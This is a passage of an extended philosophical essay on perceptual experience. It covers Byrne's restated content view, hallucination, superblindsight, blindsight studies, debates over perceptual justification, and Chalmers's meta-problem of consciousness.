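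Byrne adds that if people detected their own seeing by some inner sense, that sense should sometimes fail while their eyesight still worked. A person with excellent eyesight would then have to use the lighting and the direction of her gaze to work out whether she could see something. The nearest case he knows of is a stroke patient who had some vision left but denied that he could see. But this patient's sight was poor. He read only 51 per cent of the words on a standard test correctly and could not tell light from dark.

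None of this proves that there are no experiences. People do not notice most of what happens in their own brains, and an experience might be an event that nobody can attend to. Byrne sets his scepticism aside for the rest of the 2012 paper. But if people do not find experiences by attending to them, a philosopher who believes in them needs a theoretical reason. The content view does not give one if it can be stated without mentioning experiences.

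According to the abstract of *Experience and Content*, Byrne thinks the content view is true once restated, and he defends it against Bill Brewer and Charles Travis. He also concludes that what people visually experience to be so is fairly limited. It includes colours, shapes, distances and movements, but probably not that something is a haggis. In the lectures he had noted that nothing seems to keep looking like a haggis to someone who knows it isn't one, whereas the Müller-Lyer lines keep looking unequal even to someone who knows they are equal.

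A critic could say that Byrne has only changed the grammar, since a state of experiencing that something is so might as well be called an experience. The critic is partly right, because Byrne's restatement keeps perceptual experience if that is only a matter of how things seem. But it drops the idea of an inner particular with features of its own. Similarly, to say that a man has a limp is to say that he walks unevenly, not that he possesses some further object. In the terms used for light and demons, Byrne has revised the concept of a perceptual experience more than he has eliminated it.

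### Beginnings, durations and numbers

A straightforward argument supports keeping the noun "experience". A shopper's experience of a tomato begins when she turns to the stall and ends when she looks away, and light from the tomato causes it. Anything that begins, lasts and has a cause seems to be an event or a state.

All of this is also true of her *seeing* the tomato, which could not have happened without a tomato. Limps also begin, last and have causes. So these facts establish that something happens to the shopper, but not that it is an event of Snowdon's kind, with a nature independent of the tomato.

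It is unclear how many experiences a person has when she sees something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the contents of perception notes that a waking person normally has experiences in several senses at once, that these all contribute to an overall experience, and that the boundaries between some of them, such as smell and taste, can be hard to draw. Even within vision, someone who looks at a tomato next to a lemon might be having one experience or two. Similarly, a ten-second look could be a single experience or a long series of them. Phillips argues in *Experience and Time* against dividing experience into independent short slices and explaining the whole in terms of them. These difficulties do not show that experiences are unreal, since the waves in a bay are real and just as hard to count.

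Vision scientists appear to count experiences when they count how often something comes to look different to a person. They can do this without deciding whether each look is a separate inner thing. For example, a researcher might show people a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to face first one way and then the other, and ask them to press a key whenever it switches. She could then report that the cube switched twelve times in a minute for one person, and that each look lasted about five seconds.

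Treating experiences as inner things also raises a problem when someone sees more than one object. David Papineau holds that a sensory experience is an intrinsic property of a person, with no necessary connection to anything outside her. When she sees something yellow, she has a property he calls "yellow★", which represents yellow but is not itself a colour. Byrne asks what happens when she sees a banana next to a lemon. She cannot have yellow★ twice, so it is unclear how her experience represents two yellow things. Someone who believes in sense data could say that there are two yellow items in her mind, but Papineau rejects sense data.

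In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, Papineau describes "quasi-objects", elements of experience that persist as clusters of sensory features. He cautiously accepts a comparison with a film playing in the head. Byrne thinks such comparisons suit sense data better than properties of a person. Byrne's restated content view avoids this problem because the person experiences that there is a curved yellow thing on one side and an oval yellow thing on the other. She experiences that there are two things, but there need not be two of anything in her mind.

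### The argument from hallucination

The best argument that seeing something involves an experience comes from hallucination. Byrne imagines that while he is attending to the colour of a yellow ball, God destroys the ball but keeps Byrne's visual system in exactly the same state. Byrne notices no change. Something seems to have continued after the ball was gone, and we are inclined to call it his experience.

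H1. Someone who hallucinates a ball has an experience, although there is no ball.

H2. She may be unable to tell by reflection that she is not seeing a ball.

H3. The best explanation is that the same kind of experience occurs when someone sees a ball.

H4. So seeing a ball involves an experience that could occur without one.

Some philosophers define their terms in ways that assume the conclusion. Fiona Macpherson notes that the traditional philosophical conception of hallucination includes experiences identical in nature to those people could have while perceiving. Anyone who uses "hallucination" only for such experiences has accepted H4 before the argument starts.

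Tye defends H3 without doing this. His opponents compare seeing and hallucinating to J. L. Austin's lemon and bar of soap, which are very different things that nobody can tell apart by sight. Tye replies that the lemon and the soap have something in common that explains the mistake, since they cause experiences that people cannot tell apart. If the experiences themselves were different, something similar would have to explain why people take *them* to be alike. Perhaps both cause people to believe that they are alike, but then one has to ask in what respect. Tye thinks the simplest answer is that there is no difference in what it is like to have them.

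Hinton had already considered an objection of this kind and replied that two events may only *seem* to have a property in common. Seeing a flash and having the illusion of one both seem to be events that occur when a light flashes, but only seeing a flash is. Martin adds that H3 requires people to have considerable powers of introspection. If nothing could pass for seeing a ball without sharing the felt character of seeing one, then a person could always find out by reflection when that character was missing.

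Martin is right that people might be unable to detect a real difference, so H2 does not establish H3. But Byrne's example also relies on his visual system being in the same state before and after the ball disappears, and it would be surprising if that state made no common contribution to how things seem to him. A naïve realist can answer that the state guarantees only that he will seem to see a ball, and that before the ball disappeared he seemed to see one *because* he was seeing one.

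Even if there is something in common, it need not be an item of the kind H4 describes. On Byrne's restated view, a person who sees a yellow ball and a person who hallucinates one both experience that a yellow ball is there, and only the first is right. If two people believe that it is raining and one of them is wrong, they share a belief, but nobody supposes that the mistaken one must be aware of some inner rain. *The Representational View* similarly holds that when a person hallucinates, it merely seems to her that a certain thing is before her, and she misrepresents the world as containing it. Tye considers the proposal that the content of a hallucination has a gap where the content of a perception has an object.

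Hallucination therefore gives some reason to think that seeing and hallucinating share an attitude, but not that they share an inner object. Hinton's stricter followers would reject the shared attitude. Byrne departs from Hinton here, because he drops the noun "experience" but still holds that seeing and hallucinating have something in common.

It remains unclear how far this attitude differs from belief. In the 2007 lectures, Byrne said that a person who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion does not believe that the lines are unequal. By 2009 he held that perceptual error is due to false belief. *Premium economy* describes his later view, "belief-dependence", on which experiencing that something is so involves believing it, as knowing does. This has the odd consequence that a person who knows the illusion believes both that the lines are equal and that they are not. On this view, a person also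 cannot experience that the lines are unequal before believing it.

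## Whether perceptual knowledge needs an experience between the senses and belief

To answer a puzzle about knowledge, Byrne proposes that experiencing something involves believing it. On the standard account, the senses give a person an experience, which then causes a separate belief. In *The epistemic significance of experience*, Byrne argues that on this account nobody can explain what the experience contributes to the person's knowledge.

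### Why not pass the information straight to belief?

In Byrne's example, a man looks over a fence and sees a pink pig in spring sunshine. On the standard account, he has an experience as if the pig is pink. If he trusts his senses, the experience causes him to believe that the pig is pink, and in good conditions he knows it.

To know a pig's colour by sight, a man needs his eyes and the brain processing that extracts information about the colour. Byrne asks what the man would lose if his brain then passed that information straight to belief, with no experience in between. Byrne calls this Davidson's Challenge, although Davidson's own complaint was that sensations cause beliefs without justifying them. Byrne thinks the complaint looks weak in that form, because the right causal connection to the pig is part of what makes the man's belief knowledge. He worries instead that the experience is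 an unnecessary stage in that connection.

He compares the experience to a messenger. Suppose you could easily tell Bertie something yourself, but you ask Alys to pass it on. She may garble the message or forget it. Suppose, likewise, that sensory processing gets a pig's colour right 95 per cent of the time, and that an extra step passes on a correct result 98 per cent of the time. The chance that the correct colour reaches belief is then 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, or about 93 per cent rather than 95 per cent.

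These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes three things: errors in the extra step are independent of errors in the processing, the direct route adds no errors of its own, and the extra step never corrects a wrong result. The last assumption matters most, because if the step also corrected half of the wrong results, the total would rise to 95.6 per cent and the step would be worth having. A defender of experience might say that it helps to correct mistakes by letting a person compare how things look with what she already knows before she forms a belief. But a brain could presumably run such checks without an experience, so the defender would still have to explain why checking requires one.

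Byrne asks the defender to show that experience is useful for perceptual knowledge, not that such knowledge is impossible without it. If Bertie is too far away for you to speak to, asking Alys to pass on a message is a good solution, even if a telegram would work too. Showing that the experience helps to cause the belief isn't enough, since Alys also helps to cause Bertie's belief when you could easily have told him yourself. Byrne admits that experience might turn out to be a useless step, much as the vertebrate eye has nerves and blood vessels between the light and the cells that detect it, an arrangement no sensible designer would have chosen. He sets this possibility aside because he cannot see how evolution would have produced such a step.

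### Superblindsight

Block illustrates the challenge with an imagined case of superblindsight. Real patients with blindsight guess only when someone prompts them with a few options. Block's patient learns to prompt himself, so that the information "simply pops into his thoughts", as the solution to a problem might. He says that he knows there is an X in his blind field, but that there is nothing it is like to know it this way.

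Byrne stipulates that the superblindsighter's beliefs are at least as reliable as anyone else's. He argues that those who accept the standard account can hardly deny that such a person is possible. On that account, one could create a superblindsighter by removing the experience and connecting the senses directly to belief. If the superblindsighter knows as much about his surroundings as a sighted person does, the sighted person's experience seems to add nothing to her knowledge. This would support D2, the premise that reliable responses and the ability to make judgements explain perceptual knowledge without perceptual experience.

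Block described the superblindsighter as "just knowing", and Byrne agrees. If reliability is enough for knowledge, as reliabilists think, the superblindsighter has knowledge. Byrne adds that people seem to know some things without any associated feel. Someone who believes that whales are mammals can know that she believes it without there being anything it is like to find this out. Psychologists also argue about whether infants are born knowing anything about physical objects. Their dispute would make no sense if all knowledge had to originate in phenomenal experience.

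These examples show that knowledge does not always depend on a feel, but they are too unlike perception for Byrne's purposes. One of Block's examples, people who just know what time it is, is closer to perception. Such a person presumably trusts her sense of time because it has agreed with clocks before. If the superblindsighter had to rely on his past accuracy in the same way, his knowledge would resemble that of the chicken sexers, who, according to McDowell, have to infer a chick's sex from their own reliability.

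Mark Johnston has tried twice to say what a superblindsighter lacks. He first argued that a person must be aware of a particular spoon to make the judgment "that spoon is bent". Byrne replies that if unconscious processing can deliver information about the surroundings, nothing obvious stops it from delivering information about a particular spoon. Johnston later proposed that superblindsighters cannot defend their beliefs by citing an episode of attending to the object. This would be a disadvantage in an argument, but as Alston pointed out against Sellars, a person can be justified in a belief without being able to defend it.

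### What people with blindsight can see

Brogaard and Gatzia explain in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception* that in normal vision, information travels from the retina through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex. From there, one pathway serves the perception of objects and another guides behaviour. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) describes two opposing explanations of what patients can still do after damage to the primary visual cortex. Either they perceive unconsciously, or they have degraded conscious vision.

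Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues tested a patient, GR, in *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008). Their first two experiments reproduced the usual findings, but a third suggested that GR had severely degraded conscious vision. Phillips extends this explanation to blindsight generally in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). He draws on signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can detect something from how much evidence she requires before she reports it. A patient with faint, strange vision might say "no" when asked if she saw anything because she wouldn't call her experience seeing.

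A published reply, *Is blindsight possible under signal detection theory?* (2021), accepts that some patients remain aware of some stimuli. It maintains that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than the patient's ability to discriminate would predict. Such cases show that awareness and discrimination can differ to some degree, but not that any patient discriminates well with no awareness at all.

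More recent studies have not settled the matter. *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* (2025) compared brain scans of 39 patients with their performance on up to three tests of residual vision. The extent of damage to the primary visual cortex did not predict performance on any of the tests. Damage to area hMT+/V5 severely affected performance on all three, especially motion detection, but some patients had no residual vision even though this area was intact. These results help identify the route the visual information takes, but they do not show whether the patients experience anything when it arrives.

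Some patients report a vague awareness of "something" in the blind field, without the qualities of ordinary vision. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) uses a broad definition of visual awareness that includes these reports. The definition matters because a patient who senses only "something" still has some experience, though too little to account for a correct guess that it is an X.

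Researchers have also created a form of blindsight in mice. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (2026) describes experiments that disabled the primary visual cortex and the hippocampus. The researchers propose that these areas work in series to produce conscious vision, and that each can compensate if the other is permanently damaged. Mice cannot report whether they saw something or guessed, so the researchers had to infer consciousness from the animals' performance on a visual task.

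None of this rules out superblindsight, in which someone without any visual experience would be as well informed as a sighted person, and Byrne needs it only to be possible. But no known patient comes close to it. Real blindsight gives people poor information that they hardly ever use without prompting, and if Phillips is right, it may not be free of experience either.

### Experience as evidence

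Byrne considers three ways philosophers might answer the challenge. The oldest, which he calls the Traditional View, is that a person knows about her own experiences and uses them as evidence. A detective may come to know that a suspect committed a murder by finding the suspect's fingerprints on the knife. Similarly, the man at the fence knows that he is having an experience as if the pig is pink, and this is part of his evidence that it is. The superblindsighter would lack this evidence, like a detective without the fingerprints.

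Byrne thinks this is false, though it would answer the challenge completely. Children and animals learn much by perception, though many of them know nothing about their experiences. If they don't need such evidence, adults presumably don't either. The detective needs fingerprints only because she did not witness the murder, whereas the man is looking straight at the pig. He would need clues to its colour only if he were shut inside his own mind and had to work out what was causing his sensations.

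The objection leaves a smaller role for this kind of evidence. When John, the necktie seller, doubted his electric light, he could reason from how a tie looked. But people do this when they hesitate to believe their eyes, so such reasoning does not explain how they know things when they have no doubts.

### Experience that a person need not notice

Many philosophers now hold that an experience can justify a belief even if the person never thinks about the experience. Byrne calls this the Modern View, and counts Alston and James Pryor among its defenders. The view allows that children and animals can have perceptual knowledge. It also allows that a person can be justified in a belief that is an innocent mistake, such as a mistake about the color of a white pig when someone has shone a red light on it.

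But if the man need not notice his experience, it is less clear what he needs it for. One might say that he cannot see the pig without the experience. Byrne replies that a superblindsighter could point to and attend to things in his blind field, and so would have all the advantages of seeing even if one refused to call it seeing.

Perhaps an experience justifies a belief because of what the experience is like. Some philosophers think that what an experience is like depends only on the colours, shapes and other features that it presents, or seems to present. Others think that what it is like can change while those features stay the same. Byrne points out that, if so, it is unclear how what an experience is like bears on what a person should believe about the pig. Defenders of the Modern View therefore do better to say that experience justifies beliefs by presenting things to the perceiver.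 They must then explain why a superblindsighter, to whom nothing is presented, is any less justified.

Pryor suggests that experiences have a "phenomenal force", meaning that they represent things in such a way that it feels as if one can tell that things are so just by having the experience. Susanna Siegel and Nicholas Silins contrast seeing a black dot, which seems to reveal that a dot is there, with visualising a dot, wondering whether there is one or longing for one, which do not. Byrne objects that beliefs also purport to reveal how the world is, and nobody is justified in believing something merely because she believes it. So phenomenal force must be something more than this if it is to justify belief, and its defenders have not explained what. *Unconscious Perceptual Justification* notes that Pryor himself found it "difficult to explain".

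Byrne also objects that the Modern View relies on justification without evidence, which he regards as a dubious invention. A detective with misleading fingerprints has some justification for accusing an innocent man, because she has evidence against him. On the Modern View, the man at the fence has no such evidence, since he need not know anything about his experience, yet his mistaken belief is supposed to be justified. Byrne concedes that much of epistemology takes justification without evidence for granted. His objection would count equally against some philosophers who agree with him that the experience is dispensable.

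### Seeing that something is so

Byrne uses the name "Postmodern View" for a simplified form of McDowell's position that perceiving a thing and being deceived about it are different states. When perception goes well, a man looking at a pig *sees that* it is pink, which he can do only if it is pink. The view does not require his belief to be justified when he is deceived. It also gives experience an obvious purpose, because someone who sees that the pig is pink is in a position to know that it is.

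Byrne answers with another analogy. You hire an experienced painter to paint a wall red. He has a brush and enough red paint with him, but he hires someone else to do the job. The wall ends up red, but you could fairly complain that he wasted time and gave things another chance to go wrong. On McDowell's account, seeing that the pig is pink still comes before the belief, so it resembles the second painter, and the superblindsighter gets the same knowledge without that extra step.

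McDowell would not accept that the superblindsighter has the same knowledge as an ordinary perceiver. He could say, as with the chicken sexers, that the superblindsighter has learned to trust a response to something never present to him. Byrne's objection will not persuade anyone who thinks this presence is part of what makes perceptual knowledge valuable. But it does show that McDowell cannot explain that value by accuracy or by the ability to attend and act, because Byrne stipulates that the superblindsighter has all of these.

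### Can unconscious perception justify a belief?

Lyons thinks that a perceptual belief can be justified without any evidence. Lyons (2010), in *Precis of perception and basic beliefs*, argues that only a belief can be someone's evidence, but that perceptual beliefs do not need evidence. They are justified, unless the person has a reason to doubt them, because they come from a reliable perceptual system. Such a system has four features:

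- its lowest-level inputs come through the sense organs;
- the person has no direct voluntary control over its inputs;
- none of its intermediate stages is a conscious belief;
- it developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints.

Consciousness does not appear on this list, so Lyons concludes that even a zombie could have justified perceptual beliefs. The requirement about development deals with a familiar objection to reliabilism. If a woman suddenly began to have accurate hunches about distant events, most people would hesitate to call her beliefs justified, however reliable they were. Lyons thinks they would hesitate because her ability does not come from the right kind of system. He says that if we imagine clairvoyants whose ability meets all four conditions, we no longer feel that their beliefs are unjustified.

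In *Two dogmas of empirical justification*, Lyons argues against experience more directly. He borrows Frank Jackson's example of Mary, who sees red for the first time after a life without colour. Without some other clue, she has no idea that the colour is red, so her experience does not justify her in believing that it is. One could reply that other people's experiences include a sense of the colour *as* red, which hers lacks. But a superblindsighter might have that sense without any visual experience like Mary's. Lyons then supposes that the two conflict in one person, so that a thing looks to her as green things normally do but strikes her as red. Either she should believe that it is red, in which case the way it looks makes no difference, or she should believe that it is green, in which case the sense that it is red makes none.

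This argument depends on the assumption that ordinary experience can be divided into what Mary has and something further. Lyons acknowledges the assumption and thinks it is harmless. McDowell would reject it, because he holds that concepts are already involved in how a red thing looks to someone who has them.

Lyons also cites evidence about timing. In one experiment, people looked towards whichever of two photographs contained an animal 120 milliseconds after the photographs appeared. The brain responses that researchers have proposed as signs of conscious experience come later, at 200 to 240 milliseconds on one proposal and 300 to 500 on another, though some recent work suggests they may begin as early as 180. If people judge that there is an animal before they experience one, they cannot be basing the judgement on the experience.

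Lyons takes the eye movement to reflect a belief, since the person makes it deliberately and under instruction. But the person decided to look for animals before the photographs appeared, and what happens in the 120 milliseconds afterwards may be only a trained response, which by Brandom's standard is no more a judgement than the parrot's "That's red". The evidence better supports the claim that the brain has the relevant information before the person has the experience. Byrne needs only that claim to ask why the information does not produce a belief directly.

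Declan Smithies holds the opposite view, that perception justifies beliefs about the world only if it is phenomenally conscious. In *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, he describes someone who wakes in hospital after a neuroscientist has secretly implanted a device in her brain. A doctor holds up some fingers behind her head and asks how many there are. The device enables her to guess correctly, but Smithies thinks she has no justification for believing her answer until she learns that her guesses are reliable.

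He makes the same point about blindsight with an argument that Miyazono, in *Book Symposium*, sets out in numbered steps. In outline it runs:

B1. People with blindsight do not form beliefs directly from their unconscious visual information. They withhold belief.

B2. They are fully rational in doing so.

B3. If the information justified such beliefs without inference, they would be less than fully rational to withhold them.

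B4. So the information does not justify such beliefs without inference.

Smithies extends the conclusion to the superblindsighter. He argues that being disposed to accept beliefs that pop into your head does not make them rational, and that the superblindsighter too should withhold belief until he knows his track record.

Smithies also explains why consciousness should matter. When it seems to someone that there is an X in front of her, she is justified in believing both that there is one and that it seems so to her. If she reflects, she can work out that her belief about the X is justified. She cannot work this out from unconscious information. If such information could justify the belief that there is an X, she might be justified in believing "There is an X there, and I have no justification for believing it." Smithies thinks nobody could be justified in believing that.

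### Replies to Smithies

Miyazono objects that the argument from blindsight mixes real patients with imaginary ones. Smithies supports B1 and B2 with observations of real patients, but for B3 he stipulates that the patients have no conscious vision in the blind field and no beliefs about how reliable they are there. Miyazono thinks the stipulation about reliability is the problem. Real patients may withhold belief because they think they are unreliable. If so, their unconscious information might give them some justification, which is cancelled by their belief that they are unreliable. Patients who didn't think they were unreliable might believe what the information indicated, in which case B1 would be false of them.

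This objection is serious because real patients do have a reason for caution. Someone who has always seen normally and now finds that part of her visual field is blank has good reason to distrust hunches about what is there. A fairer test would be a person who had obtained visual information without experience since infancy. It is much less obvious that she should withhold belief until she has checked how reliable her beliefs are. Lyons can say that this person's beliefs are justified and still agree with Smithies about the woman in hospital, since that woman's device did not develop through learning and innate constraints.

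*Unconscious Perceptual Justification* describes a case in which unconscious perception seems to guide a reasonable choice. Brain damage left a patient known as P.S. unaware of the left side of things. Researchers showed her two drawings of a house, one with flames coming out of its left side, and asked which house she would rather live in. She thought the question was silly because the houses were the same, but when pressed she chose the one not on fire about 75 to 80 per cent of the time. *Unconscious Perceptual Justification* treats this as evidence that information she was not conscious of gave her reasons. It acknowledges that Phillips has questioned whether she failed to see the flames or was only reluctant to say so. Even if she did fail to see them, the information might have influenced her choice without justifying any belief about a fire.

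The paper then poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that only conscious perception justifies beliefs. If consciousness consists in what a state does, the leading theories of what it does give no reason to think that it adds justification. If consciousness is something more than that, it is mysterious why it should affect what people ought to believe. Smithies could answer that his account of reflection removes the mystery, because a conscious experience justifies beliefs about itself as well as about the world. But infants do not reflect on their justification, and Smithies agrees that they can know things by perception. He therefore has to say that experience justifies infants' beliefs by making available a line of thought that they cannot follow.

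In a comment on Smithies's post, Jessie Munton raised another difficulty. Suppose a superblindsighter has a slight feeling whenever his unconscious vision is at work, with none of the richness of seeing. If experience matters because it lets a person know that she has a source of information, this feeling might do just as well. Smithies replied that a feeling of confidence itself needs justification, whereas a perceptual experience does not. That is a real difference, but he again relies on phenomenal force to explain why perceptual experiences are exempt.

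Silins (2025), in *Blindsight, blandsight, and blingsight*, sides with Smithies's critics, arguing that unconscious perception can justify beliefs about the world even when the perceiver is not attending to what she perceives. Byrne, in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*, discusses another part of Smithies's theory, that justification depends only on a person's mental states. He notes that someone could accept this and still reject a special role for phenomenal experience, if she thought that knowing is a mental state and that a person's evidence is what she knows.

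### Experience as a way of knowing

Byrne's own answer to the challenge relies on the idea that knowing is a mental state. He removes the step from experience to belief by making belief part of experience, though he does not claim that experience can be analysed into a belief plus something else.

Byrne thinks the experience contributes to knowledge only when perception goes well. The man at the fence then *senses* that the pig is pink, and sensing it is a way of knowing it, as remembering it would be. The knowledge is also immediately available for reasoning and action, whereas a memory can be hard to retrieve. In the analogy, the painter now does the job himself, and the crimson paint is not a middleman because painting the wall crimson is one way of painting it red.

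Sensing that a pig is pink takes more than having both an experience as if it is pink and the knowledge that it is. Suppose the light is too dim for a man to make out the pig's colour, but someone stimulates his brain so that he has an experience as if it is pink. A friend has already told him, truthfully, that it is pink. He has both the experience and the knowledge, but he does not know the colour by perception.

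Byrne thinks superblindsight is no longer a threat, because there is no separate experience to remove from between the senses and belief. Imagining a superblindsighter would require imagining someone with exactly our visual processing but no phenomenal experience. That raises the ordinary question about zombies, which Byrne considers a different problem.

An eliminativist could accept nearly all of Byrne's account. He agrees with R4 that perceptual knowledge needs no further state between sensory processing and perceptual judgement. He says sensing has all the hallmarks of an experience, but the eliminativist may wonder why she should not simply call it "knowing by perception". If he answers that there is something it is like to sense that a pig is pink, he needs to explain why this matters to knowledge, which is the problem about zombies that he set aside. His solution gives a clear role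 to perceptual experience but not to phenomenal experience.

The usual objection to making belief part of experience comes from illusions that the viewer knows about, such as spots that appear to move when the viewer knows they are still. In *Perception and Judgement*, Peebles (2012) defends the related theory that experiences are judgements, and says that such conflicts between appearance and belief are the main reason the theory has historically been unpopular.

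Byrne borrows his reply from D. M. Armstrong, who suggested that a stronger belief can hold a weaker one in check. The viewer does believe that the spots are moving, but her belief that they are stationary prevents her from acting on it. Byrne thinks that something similar may happen in delusions and other irrational beliefs. He adds that some animals probably cannot help believing their senses, so they show no sign of a separate step between experience and belief. He finds it more likely that humans evolved a way to inhibit such beliefs than a new kind of experience without belief.

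An eliminativist could give the same reply about the woman who glimpsed a man in a ruined chapel and decided that she had imagined him. On this account, the woman's grounds for thinking someone was there lay in a belief that she formed and then suppressed, so the eliminativist can explain the case without an experience distinct from judgement.

But people usually reason from their beliefs, bet on them and are surprised when they turn out to be wrong. The viewer who knows the illusion does none of this with her supposed belief that the spots are moving. People with delusions, by contrast, often assert them and sometimes act on them. If all that remains of the suppressed belief is that the spots still look as though they are moving, it closely resembles the state that the standard account places before belief. Byrne could reply that the belief would guide the viewer's behaviour again if the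 inhibition failed, for instance when she was tired or in a hurry. A defender of the standard account would expect the same behaviour, but would say that the tired viewer had stopped resisting her experience and only then formed the belief.

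## Whether phenomenal experience explains anything

Byrne gave perceptual experience a role as a way of knowing, but he left open whether its feel matters to that role. A similar doubt arises about everything else people do. A shopper sees a tomato, picks it up and tells the stallholder that it is a gorgeous red. If events in her eyes, brain and muscles explain all of this, including the remark, then the way the red looks to her seems to add nothing to the explanation.

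Applied to phenomenal experience alone, the argument from explanatory dispensability runs as follows.

P1. Physical and functional processes explain everything people do, including what they say and judge about their own experience.

P2. Phenomenal experience would add nothing to these explanations.

P3. Serious inquiry should drop whatever adds nothing to its explanations.

P4. So serious inquiry should drop phenomenal experience.

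Some realists accept P1 and P2 and object only to P3. They reply that experience is a datum, so belief in it can be justified even if it does not explain anything else. Others reject P1 or P2, which are different claims because something can contribute to a process even if a good explanation of the process never mentions it.

### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

P1 seems harmless when applied to picking up a tomato, but is more surprising when applied to the remark about the colour, since we would expect the shopper to call the red gorgeous because of how it looks to her.

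In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) argues that physical processes cannot explain experience. Yet he does not dispute that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that physical events have only physical causes, or that behaviour has a physical explanation. Talking and writing are behaviour, so he has to accept that physical processes explain why he says they cannot explain experience, and that this explanation need not mention experience. He calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement.

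Chalmers's zombie twin has the same brain and types the same book, including the chapters arguing that people have experience and zombies don't. Only Chalmers is right about himself, although the same causes led both of them to write. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that the physical author of such papers writes them "for no valid reason" and is right only by "a separate and additional miracle".

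Chalmers thinks the paradox does not refute his view, and it is not a contradiction. But it means that Chalmers, one of the best-known opponents of P4, has conceded P1 and must explain why P2 does not follow.

### Why people say there is a problem

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why processes in the brain give rise to experience at all. In a 2018 paper, Chalmers recommends that philosophers and scientists also work on what he calls the meta-problem, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem.

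People say that they cannot see how experience could be physical, that science alone could never teach anyone what it is like to see red, that your red might be my green, and that a perfect physical copy of a person might feel nothing. If physical and functional processes explain all behaviour, they explain these remarks too. Chalmers asks for an explanation in topic-neutral terms, without using "consciousness" or an equivalent word. This rules out saying that people find experience puzzling because they notice that it is puzzling.

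Nobody knows how widely people share these reactions. Gottlieb and Lombrozo found in an experiment that people think science will have more trouble explaining things tied to subjective experience. In a survey of professional philosophers, 56 per cent endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27 per cent endorsed non-physicalism. Chalmers points out that a physicalist may feel inclined towards dualism but still reject it.

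There are several partial explanations of why experience seems mysterious. Any intelligent system will probably need a model of its own states, and such a model might make them seem simpler and stranger than they are. Chalmers objects that people also represent their own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, without finding them mysterious in the way they find pain mysterious. Other philosophers think people pick out their experiences with special concepts that work like the word "this", or like the ability to recognise a certain kind of cactus. But recognising a cactus doesn't lead people to think that cacti are not physical. Chalmers thinks a more promising idea is that the brain represents a person as standing in a simple, direct relation to qualities such as red, and as directly aware of her own experiences.

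P1 is therefore a reasonable expectation, given how much of behaviour neuroscience already explains, but it is not yet established. It also needs qualifying, because Chalmers thinks that a pain is part of what makes a belief a belief about pain, so an explanation that leaves out pain could not fully explain the belief. The meta-problem covers only the judgement that one has *some* special property that one knows about in a special way and that physics seems unable to explain, and a zombie might make that judgement too. An eliminativist who takes P1 to cover beliefs about pain as well as this judgement assumes something that many realists deny.

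### From explanation to debunking

If psychologists could explain why people believe in God without supposing that God exists, many people would conclude that the belief was unjustified. A solution to the meta-problem might undermine belief in experience in the same way. Chalmers sets out the argument roughly as follows.

M1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.

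M2. If there is such an explanation, our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

M3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The idea behind M2 is that if consciousness has nothing to do with why people believe in it, they could be right only by luck. This gives entity eliminativists a better argument than one based on D6, the premise that it is reasonable to disbelieve in whatever explains nothing. Many real things might explain nothing, but M3 removes the reason for believing in experience.

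Whether M1 and M2 are both true depends on what "independent" means. A neuroscientist might explain why someone believes there is a table in front of her by describing only her brain, and the same brain events could occur if she were hallucinating. Her belief is still justified if a table caused those events. A physicist could likewise describe the particles without using the word "table", although some of them make up the table. Chalmers concludes that M2 is plausible only if consciousness neither causes the processes in the explanation, nor makes them up, nor consists in them. A solution to the meta-problem would show only that the explanation need not mention consciousness.

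The same point applies to P2. If an explanation of what the shopper says does not mention how the tomato looks to her, that may be because the look has no effect, or because the explanation includes the look under another description.

Chalmers still admits to some discomfort. One can restate the argument in terms of what people are disposed to say, rather than whether their beliefs are justified. If something other than consciousness explains why people are disposed to say that they are conscious, it looks like a coincidence that they are right. In *Consciousness and Coincidence*, Pautz (2020) questions how Chalmers formulates this worry and develops his own version.

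White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that research on the meta-problem will bring us closer to solving the hard problem. Each main position can explain in its own way why people say what they do about experience, and White thinks nobody can tell which explanation is correct without already holding a position. This seems right if the research succeeds. But if neuroscientists kept finding remarks about experience that had no sufficient physical cause, there would be reason to doubt P1.

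### Epiphenomenalism

Epiphenomenalists accept P1 and P2. In their view, a burn causes changes in a person's brain that make her pull her hand away, cry out and feel pain. The pain itself causes nothing, so she would have reacted the same way without it. *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism* quotes Chalmers's admission that his view "makes experience explanatorily irrelevant". He was also attracted, however, to the idea that experience belongs to the inner nature of matter.

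Epiphenomenalists can leave physics and physiology as they are, but they have to give up the belief that people avoid fires because burns hurt. Their view also makes it hard to explain why burns hurt. If pain has no effects, natural selection cannot have favoured it, and people would have survived just as well if burns had felt delightful, as long as their hands still jerked away.

An epiphenomenalist can reply that laws of nature connect brain states with experiences, so it is no accident that people who say they are in pain usually are. Chalmers accepts that this removes some of the coincidence but thinks it lucky that we have these laws. Under different laws, people might have felt pleasure whenever they complained of pain, or felt nothing. All knowledge relies on laws of nature that might have been different, but usually the thing known helps produce the belief about it, as a fire helps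 produce the belief that there is a fire. According to epiphenomenalists, a pain never helps produce the belief that one is in pain.

They can also reject M2 by denying that a belief about pain is justified by its causes. Chalmers has held that acquaintance, a direct relation to one's own experience, justifies such beliefs. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, objects that such a relation could not affect what anyone thinks, remembers or says. The epiphenomenalist has conceded P1 and P2, and so can resist P4 only by insisting that experience is a datum.

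### Interactionism

Dualist interactionists reject P1. Descartes thought the mind moves the brain through the pineal gland. Some contemporary interactionists think consciousness collapses the quantum wave function, turning a range of possible outcomes into a definite one. If either view is right, the shopper calls the tomato gorgeous partly because of how it looks to her, and the physical causes of her remark are not enough to explain it.

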